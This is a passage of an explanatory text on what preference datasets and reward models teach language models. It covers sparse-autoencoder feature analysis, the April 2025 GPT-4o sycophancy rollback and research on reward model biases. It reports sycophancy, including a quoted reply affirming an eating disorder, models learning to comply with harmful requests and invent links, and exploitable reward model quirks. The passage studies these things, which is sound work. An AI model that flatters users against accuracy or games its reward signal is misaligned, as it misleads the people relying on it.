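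Movva and colleagues call the differences between paired answers a dataset's measurable preferences. Its expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer annotators chose. If both answers in every pair take a secular view of family life, the labels can't show whether annotators would have preferred a traditional one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that models can't learn certain preferences from data collected in the usual ways, and introduces the Community Alignment dataset as a remedy.

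Community Alignment and PRISM gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values but obtained the chatbot answers differently. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the chatbot engages with a subject such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers at a time, under instructions to express diverse values. Those answers differ more in content, for example in whether they recommend luxury or a tight budget.

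A developer can find this out before paying for any labels. It also affects how to interpret a recovered criterion, because a missing preference may mean that the annotators didn't care about it or that they never saw a pair that could reveal it.

### From two answers to 32 features

The method has five steps:

1. **Subtract.** An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The program subtracts answer B's numbers from answer A's.
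2. **Compress.** A sparse autoencoder, a small network, rewrites the 1,536 differences as 32 features. Only about four of them are active (not zero) for a typical pair.
3. **Describe.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times with different pairs.
4. **Check.** GPT-5 mini reads each description and says which answer in 300 other pairs fits it better, or that neither does. The program keeps the description whose verdicts correlate best with the feature's values, and drops the feature if even that correlation could be chance.
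5. **Regress.** The program estimates how each remaining feature affects the choice between answers of equal length.

The second step works like this, with d for the list of differences and z for the features:

z = W × d, keeping only the largest values and setting the rest to zero

reconstruction of d = V × z

Training adjusts the weights W and V to bring the reconstruction as close as possible to d. With only about four features available per pair, the network does best if each feature stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does. (Researchers also train sparse autoencoders inside reward models, to study the criterion a model has adopted.)

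The descriptions are the method's weak point. On average, GPT-5 mini's verdicts correlated only 0.33 with the features' values, and about 20 of the 32 features passed the check. Only 5 passed when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way to summarise many numbers. A short phrase captures only part of what makes a feature active, so Movva and colleagues advise reading a range of examples before relying on a description. The length of the list also depends partly on how many features the researchers choose to use. On Community Alignment, 24 of 32 features were distinct and describable, compared with 72 of 128.

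For each feature, the regression in the last step is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × z + γ × difference in length)

Here σ is the function that turns a reward model's scores into probabilities. The weight β is the feature's effect, γ is the effect of length in words, and α is a constant. Without the length term, β for a feature such as "gives detailed explanations" could reflect a general preference for long answers.

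Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is answer A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when answer B has more. The program randomly decides which answer counts as A, so these two chances should add up to about 100%. An effect of −31 points therefore means the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and loses about 65.5%.

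### How much of people's choices the features predict

The study covers seven datasets and concentrates on five: PRISM; Community Alignment; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection on helpful and harmless answers; and pairs of Reddit comments, where the "preferred" comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other. Movva and colleagues removed questions with a correct answer, such as maths problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

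The researchers compared predictions from the features with those of a reward model trained on the same labels. As in the bail study, the measure is AUC. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen pair in which response A won scores higher than one in which response B won, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
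|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

The 67% is the average of the five shares. Calculating the share from the two average AUCs instead gives (0.672 − 0.5) / (0.766 − 0.5) ≈ 65%.

The features thus account for nearly everything the reward model learned about Arena users, but less than a third of what it learned from HH-RLHF. A regression on all 1,536 embedding differences has an average AUC of about 0.70, so roughly two thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from the embeddings rather than the autoencoder. This may be partly because the embeddings cover only the answers. Adding information about how each answer relates to its prompt raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF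 from 0.647 to 0.674.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a forerunner of the study, found that on other data too, 5 to 10 concepts per dataset accounted for much of what embeddings could predict.

Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations, which their method had not used, with the features active in the same pair. At least one active feature matched 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. One annotator chose a bicycle route because the list format made it easier to follow, and the strongest feature in that pair was the use of lists instead of prose. Another annotator liked a plot outline for its structure, but the strongest feature was a focus on time management, presumably because the outline gave a length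 in minutes for each part of the story.

This shows that the features often concern things the annotators noticed, but not that the regression has the direction right. The language model was told to ignore direction, so "does not discuss AI" would match an explanation from an annotator who enjoyed the discussion of AI. The explanations are also only people's own accounts of their choices, and the stockings study gives some reason to doubt such accounts.

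### Refusals, jokes and sustainability

Refusing a request had the largest effect on Arena, at −31 points. Movva and colleagues found that in the pairs where this feature was strongest, one chatbot had properly refused a toxic request, the other had often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions also did worse (−14 points), even when neither chatbot refused outright. HH-RLHF's annotators tended to have the opposite preference, and answers that complied with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points.

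Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features from different datasets are not directly comparable. To compare datasets, the researchers chose some general features and had GPT-5 mini mark them in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and Arena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stressed harms and drawbacks raised that chance on Reddit but lowered it on Community Alignment.

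The same person may upvote a joke on Reddit and mark it down when paid to rate a helpful assistant, so these contrasts don't necessarily reflect different kinds of people. The contrasts still matter because developers commonly train one model on a mixture of such datasets. Opposite preferences could then cancel out, or the preferences in the larger dataset could prevail without anyone having chosen them.

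A feature's effect can easily mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had an effect of −34 points, so they won only about a third of the time. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so the low win rate may not mean that they cared little about the environment.

The examples suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the annotators may have preferred answers that kept to the question. One user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. A beginner asked for help building a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. The model that wrote the answers had been told to express diverse values, which probably led it to bring up sustainability when users hadn't asked about it. One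 annotator even praised an answer about a Barcelona restaurant for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients.

However, the effect of sustainability varied reliably with annotators' politics and country, which suggests that irrelevance is only part of the explanation and that their values also mattered.

The method can't separate the two explanations because the features describe the answers without the prompts. A reward model also receives the prompt, but it could still learn to penalize sustainability in general, even when a user asks how to cut a household's emissions. Collecting pairs in which sustainability is relevant to the request would help prevent this.

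### Which difference drove the choice?

Movva and colleagues acknowledge they can't be sure any feature influenced the annotators. Developers can still use the analysis to anticipate what a model might pick up, as with the padding that Inverse Constitutional AI found, but it is weaker evidence about the annotators' criterion. Testing whether a feature influences annotators would take an experiment, such as rewriting answers to change only that feature and asking new annotators to choose, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with faces.

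*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The student probably wanted small classes, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and the choice alone fits both explanations. The paper's method narrows the possible explanations by asking a language model for reasons someone might choose each alternative. The model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. The method then finds the direction in the embeddings that corresponds to each dimension and uses only those directions to infer a person's preferences.

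After each choice, participants saw statements about what they apparently liked or disliked, which they could change or remove. In experiments with about 450 people on moral dilemmas and another 450 on films, the chosen dimensions predicted new choices significantly better than random ones did. Participants' corrections could improve the predictions further, and people consistently preferred the corrected profiles.

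This approach rules out the alphabet, but it would also rule out any influence too implausible for a language model to generate. The bail researchers would probably not have found the effect of heavy faces if they had started with a list of sensible reasons for jailing someone. An autoencoder can find features nobody would have suggested, but it also includes some that influenced no one. The dimensions from language models' reasons also covered only about 6% of the variation for chatbot answers, compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. Neither experiment with participants used chatbot answers.

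### Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Findeis and colleagues' on five datasets, taking the top ten features from their own method and the top ten principles from the other for each dataset. With length held constant, 43 of the 50 features reliably predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When all 20 from a dataset were included in the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained reliable, so each method found predictors that the other missed.

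The count may understate what Inverse Constitutional AI found, because some of its principles concern length and add little to a regression that already includes length. On one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, more principles than features survived the joint regression (8 against 4).

On Arena, none of the principles covered the preference for unsafe answers or for headings and bullet points. They tended to be general, such as answering "with creativity and clarity", which is of little help to a developer looking for faults in the data. This is probably because a language model asked to explain a choice tends to offer a respectable reason, rather than say that the answer complied with a toxic request. The autoencoder's features come from the texts, so a language model only has to describe a difference.

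### A weight for each annotator

Named features also allow a more readable alternative to a separate head for each annotator. For a feature j and annotator a, the regression becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βⱼₐ × zⱼ + γ × difference in length)

The weights βⱼₐ follow a bell curve across annotators, with mean βⱼ and standard deviation τⱼ. A large τⱼ means annotators disagree about the feature.

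In the Community Alignment dataset, the most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of lists. Its mean weight was −0.37, which indicates an average preference for lists, and its standard deviation was 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A single reward model trained on everyone's labels would learn to favour lists for these annotators too.

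The researchers then personalised only this feature's weight and kept the others the same for everyone. Training on 16 of an annotator's conversations raised the model's AUC on that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, and personalising all the weights might work better. But with only one weight personalised, a developer can see exactly what has changed, and can give people the layout they like without also tailoring the politics of the answers.

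### Reversing the labels

Arena's votes against refusals matter because developers train on them. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena and tested it on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2* (2025), where a model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The Arena model scored 8.9%, so far below chance that it must have learned to prefer unsafe answers.

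The researchers took the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and retrained the model. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other subjects, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. This small change removed the model's preference for unsafe answers, although the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

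Reversing the same labels also changed Arena's ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 rating points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model rated 112 points above another would win about 66% of their comparisons.

Movva and colleagues call the original labels "misaligned", but the users had picked the answer they liked better, not misapplied a safety policy. After the reversal, those 1,000 labels reflect the developer's criterion, and the rest still reflect the users'. This is a legitimate correction on Coyne's extension model, where annotators stand in for the designers, but it falsifies the evidence if the labels are meant to show what people want.

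The reversal also treats all the strongest examples alike. One hints at a sexual relationship between a woman and her dog. Another, which many readers would accept as black comedy, is a mock interview implying that the survivor of a plane crash ate the other passengers.

Removing the disputed pairs is milder than reversing them, because it doesn't credit anyone with a choice they never made. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares the two methods on OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. Training on preference pairs had made this model more willing to fulfil harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers identified the change in the model's internal numbers associated with this behaviour, then flagged the 30,000 of 378,000 training pairs that pushed most strongly in the same direction. Removing these pairs reduced harmful answers by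 63%, with no loss in tests of maths, instruction following or willingness to answer harmless questions. Reversing them reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered the maths score.

### Predicting what a chatbot will learn

Movva and colleagues trained only reward models, so their results don't show whether a chatbot trained on the same pairs would adopt the preferences they found. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the internal numbers of the model to be trained, instead of to a separate model's embeddings. They grouped the autoencoder's features and measured how much more often each group appeared in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones in Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. Then they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how its answers changed.

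The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed (an R² of 0.9). For narrower predictions about how the model would respond to particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate on other prompts. Still, this is direct evidence that differences between preferred and rejected answers become part of the criterion the model adopts.

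Some of the narrow predictions concerned behaviour that researchers would be unlikely to test. Ai2 (2026), which built Dolci, describes a group of prompts for fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Training on Dolci made the model more willing to write such stories and, more seriously, more likely to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction.

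Bhalla and colleagues list ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted feature without reversing any labels. Besides removing examples or parts of them, developers can

- ask for the feature in the prompt during training, so that the model attributes it to the request and not to good answers in general;
- shift the model's internal numbers towards the feature during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it;
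- subtract the feature from the reward.

The last of these replaces the reward r with

r′ = r − λ × s

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the feature and λ sets the size of the penalty. The developer still overrides part of the annotators' criterion, but the override is now a single number that others can inspect and dispute, and the original labels survive.

These interventions worked better on some features than on others. In tests on formatting habits such as bold type and emojis, the most reliable were removing the relevant words from training and penalising the feature in the reward. But Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the work, reports only partial success with two subtler habits. After training on Dolci, the model gave more web links in answers on sensitive topics, and almost all of them were invented. It also began to praise users who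 asked grand but meaningless questions about physics. Standard tests for flattery had shown almost no change, because the habit appeared only with this kind of question.

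## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and learning from users' approval

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

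Besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

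OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and watched the early reactions over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

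### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on examples of ideal answers and then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model.

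The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and changes to how OpenAI used memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

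An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user has a bad business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the honest answer still scores higher overall, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 is more than 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If memory then lets the chatbot tailor its flattery to the user, and this raises the flattering answer's lead on thumbs to 4.5 points, the flattering answer scores higher overall, because 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. Adding the thumbs signal or memory alone would have left the honest answer ahead, so testing the two changes separately would have missed the problem.

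### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the evaluation and A/B test results were good, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

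The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of label it had just added to training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, however it earns them. Toxicity filters had a similar problem when developers tested them on comments from the same source as the training data.

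OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

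### What a thumbs-up records

The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so OpenAI had a written criterion for its model. But the thumbs-up button comes with no definition, so users decide what it means. One person may click it because the answer fixed a spreadsheet, another because it took their side in a quarrel.

A thumbs-up also differs from a paid annotator's label in two ways that favour agreement. It comes from the person whose plan or opinion the answer has just praised, and that person can give it before knowing the outcome, such as whether a business plan worked. Even a deserved thumbs-up can mislead, because a good answer agrees with users when they are right, and a model trained on their approval may learn to agree with them even when they are wrong.

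Agreement is also easy to produce. A chatbot that can't find the bug in a user's program can still call the program impressive. If users approve of both finding the bug and praising the program, training will tend to strengthen whichever behavior the model can produce more often with the least change.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a condition for when this happens. The direction of the change depends on the covariance, before training, between agreeing with the user's belief and the reward. For a small amount of optimisation, and with each answer either agreeing or not, this works out as

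change in rate of agreement ≈ λ × p × (1 − p) × (average reward when agreeing − average reward otherwise)

where p is the rate of agreement before training and λ is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and those answers score on average half a point higher than the rest. With λ = 1, the rate rises by about 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, to 28%. The users don't have to value agreement for itself, because any gap in average reward has this effect, whatever its cause. In the paper's experiments such gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration tested.

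### Agreement in Anthropic's preference data

Researchers had found a preference for agreement in human labels 18 months before the incident. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) began by showing that five chatbots deferred to users. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then analysed 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to see whether human labels encouraged this behaviour.

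Movva and colleagues' later method discovers features automatically, but Sharma and colleagues chose theirs in advance. They had Claude 2 suggest possible features, merged the similar ones and kept 23. These included being truthful, concise, funny, authoritative, and in agreement with beliefs that the user had stated or implied. GPT-4 then read each conversation and said which of the two answers had more of each feature, or that they were similar. The model of people's choices is a logistic regression:

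P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁ × φ₁ + α₂ × φ₂ + … + α₂₃ × φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are similar. Each α is the feature's weight. The regression is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single best one. It starts by assuming that every weight is close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, so a weight ends up large only if the data support it.

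With only 23 numbers, the regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with roughly 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. But some of the features, such as "better written" and "more relevant", come close to asking GPT-4 which answer is better, so part of the accuracy may come from GPT-4's overall judgment of the answers.

Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Sharma and colleagues checked this by refitting the regression with a sixth of the data left out, and again with individual features left out. In some of these versions, sounding authoritative was a better predictor than agreement. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's views would be chosen at most about 56% of the time, all else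 equal. Being truthful also raised that chance.

A preference of that size is hard to notice in any one pair, but reinforcement learning applies it to every answer. Its effect on the trained model was still mixed. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it more often adjusted its feedback to what users hoped to hear and more often repeated their mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers generated up to 32 answers and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often than before. With the same reward model, the selected answers were even less sycophantic when the conversation opened with a request for the truth.

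In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their errors show that false answers can persuade people, but not that people enjoy being agreed with.

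OpenAI could have run a similar analysis on its thumbs data by asking a language model whether the answers users approved agreed with the user more often than the others did. OpenAI doesn't mention such an analysis in either of its statements.

### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's agreement with users changes how they rate it. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

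People who talked to the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Users thus gave higher ratings to the version that left them less willing to make amends, and a developer would want a measure of good advice to do the opposite.

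In two further experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, reports that participants across all three experiments, 2,405 people in total, rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not significantly change its influence on their judgement.

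The experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have been marking down the chatbot that condemned them as much as rewarding the one that flattered them. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so the agreeable version may sometimes have been right. The experiments show that people rate approval above disapproval, but not that they would rate flattery above tactful, balanced advice.

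### How much was due to the thumbs signal?

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It made several changes at once and has not published the feedback data or how it weighted the reward signals. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differ only in whether they use the thumbs signal, and compare their answers.

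Some evidence also suggests that sycophancy often starts before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage of their training. After training on example answers, but before training on preference pairs, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models rarely dropped a stated answer when challenged before developers trained them as assistants, while every later version did so at least sometimes.

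These results make it harder to blame human preferences for sycophancy in general. However, other AI models trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers, so Yang and colleagues could not rule out that the preferences had entered through those answers. One of their tests also counts emotional validation as sycophancy, so part of the early rise may be ordinary warmth.

The results do little to explain the sycophancy of the April 2025 update, because the previous GPT-4o had also gone through all the usual stages of training and was noticeably less sycophantic. Something in the update caused the difference, whether it was the thumbs signal or another change.

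### Sycophancy in late 2026

Leading models still gave way to users in the autumn of 2026. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with a simulated user who put pressure on them over five messages, for example by repeating a request or citing personal experience. A second language model scored whether each assistant held to the evidence. In the 390 scenarios about sycophancy, failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not represent everyday use. Of the failures that the scoring model cited, 94% came after the assistant's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

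Unlike a thumbs-up, this test scores agreement and kindness separately. An assistant should acknowledge that a user feels humiliated without endorsing the claim that people laughed at. The distinction turned out to matter when Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first:

| GPT-6 Astra's instructions | Gave way or flattered | Ignored or misjudged the user's feelings |
|---|---|---|
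| Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |

A third set of instructions, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy to 8.2% without making its responses colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

The models failed most often in conversations about family and friends and least often in those about science and technology. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which compared ten somewhat older models, likewise found more sycophancy in advice about personal conflicts than in advice about work conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed 1.8 were the most.

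## Reading the criterion out of a trained model

A search of OpenAI's thumbs-up data might have shown that users reward agreement, but not how much of that preference the updated GPT-4o had learned. Researchers have to examine the trained model to find that out. In some ways this is easier than studying people. Hoffman's clinicians could rate only a hundred or so profiles, and he couldn't observe their thinking. A reward model can score hundreds of thousands of answers, and anyone with a copy of it can read and change its internal numbers.

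### Features that change a reward model's score

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) is an early attempt, on a reward model with 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and obtained about 32,000 features from each. They then took the 2,000 pairs of answers that the model scored most differently and worked through these steps:

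1. Estimate how much the score would change if each feature were missing.
2. Remove the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, and measure the real change.
3. Read the texts in which a feature is active and guess what it represents.
4. Edit an answer to add or remove that thing, and check whether the score moves as expected.

Features for "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses lowered the score. Removing the "I don't know" feature from one answer raised its score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features raised the score, and some of these were easy to exploit. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" after "France's capital is Paris" raised its score. Correct answers to several simple questions also scored higher when the researchers added that the user was right and the chatbot was wrong.

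A reader of the post traced two of the penalties back to the labels. In HH-RLHF's training data, "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. A model that always marked down the answer with the link would agree with the labels on about 83% of these pairs. The same rule for "I don't know" would agree 58% of the time. Annotators may have had good reasons to reject many of the answers with links, but the model learned to penalize links in general.

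The features usually explained only part of the difference between two scores, even when the researchers removed several at once. Features for famous names and films seemed important, but no edit based on them worked.

### Probes for learned feedback patterns

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) looked inside language models that had been through preference training. They used probes, small models that predict something from another model's internal numbers, to detect "learned feedback patterns". These are changes in a model's internal numbers that training produced and that help the model earn better feedback.

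Their most informative test used a known criterion. Three small language models learned to complete film reviews, and a program rewarded them using a dictionary in which people had rated words from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive):

reward = sum of the ratings of the words / 5, kept between −10 and +10

The probes mostly failed to recover each word's rating from the models' internal numbers. The dictionary rates "precious" 2.7, but one probe predicted −0.81. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.02 and 0.09 for the three models, and only the highest value was statistically significant. A tau of 0.09 means that the probe puts two words in the right order about 55% of the time. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, getting 76% to 92% correct.

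A wrong rating could mean that the model had learned the wrong value for the word or that the probe had misread the model. Marks and colleagues found larger errors for words the model rarely wrote, which is some evidence for the first explanation, but they could not rule out the second.

On two other tasks, the probes only had to separate good examples from bad ones, and their accuracy was much higher, at least 99.8%. But the examples were deliberate rewrites, such as a toxic and a harmless version of the same text. A language model can probably tell those apart before any preference training, so the result is weak evidence of what the training added.

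### Newer methods for reward models

Both of these projects tried to explain a finished model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead built a reward model that has to calculate its score from an autoencoder's features:

score = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + … + wₘ × zₘ

Here z is how active a feature is, and w is its weight, which the model learns from preference pairs. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. A feature that GPT-4o described as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080.

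Hoffman's equations only imitated a clinician's judgements, whereas this weighted sum is the last step of the model's own calculation. The earlier steps, which determine how active each feature is, remain as hard to interpret as before. The design did not make the model less accurate: the model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on a similar Llama model. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly moved.

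The feature descriptions are still imprecise. The feature labelled "ethical considerations" was also active on a routine offer to answer further questions, so a developer who increased its weight to promote ethics might also get more polite sign-offs.

*SAFER* (2025) searches existing reward models for the features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers, then has GPT-4o judge which of them concern safety. *RewardExplainer* (2026) explains a reward model's preferences in words, and keeps an explanation only if it passes a counterfactual test. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six suspect preferences in one reward model, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training on examples designed around such preferences made three reward models more robust.

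Strong, recent models also have faults like these. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Scores also depended on the order of the answers and on whether an answer resembled a particular model's style. Adjusting the models' internal numbers reduced the simpler biases, but others persisted.

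### Scoring every one-word reply

Researchers can test every possible reply to a prompt if replies are kept very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment that a model handles as a unit, and each of these models has between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them.

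Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The one built on Google's Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, and the one built on Meta's Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model mainly to fragments of computer code. But the Gemma model also scored "blacks" near the bottom, and the Llama model did the same with "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in rejected answers, so the models learned to mark down the words themselves. Toxicity filters learned to do something similar.

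The researchers also asked the models for the worst thing ever. Some replies, such as "depends", scored well on both questions, whereas the ranking would have reversed if the models had treated "worst" as the opposite of "best". Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word was, this held for eight of the ten models on the "worst" question but only two on the "best" question.

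The researchers compared the models with people using a website where visitors choose between pairs of Wikipedia topics. The site had collected 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 topics. The average tau between a model's ranking and the visitors' was 0.29, which means they put two topics in the same order about 65% of the time. Between two models, the average was 0.55, or the same order about 78% of the time. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it around 320th on average. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models placed it 6,591st.

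The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures with the topics. One-word replies also differ from the answers that reward models normally score. A low score for "Black people" as the greatest thing ever gives developers something specific to test, but it doesn't prove that a model would mark down a good paragraph about Black history.

### The same labels with different starting models

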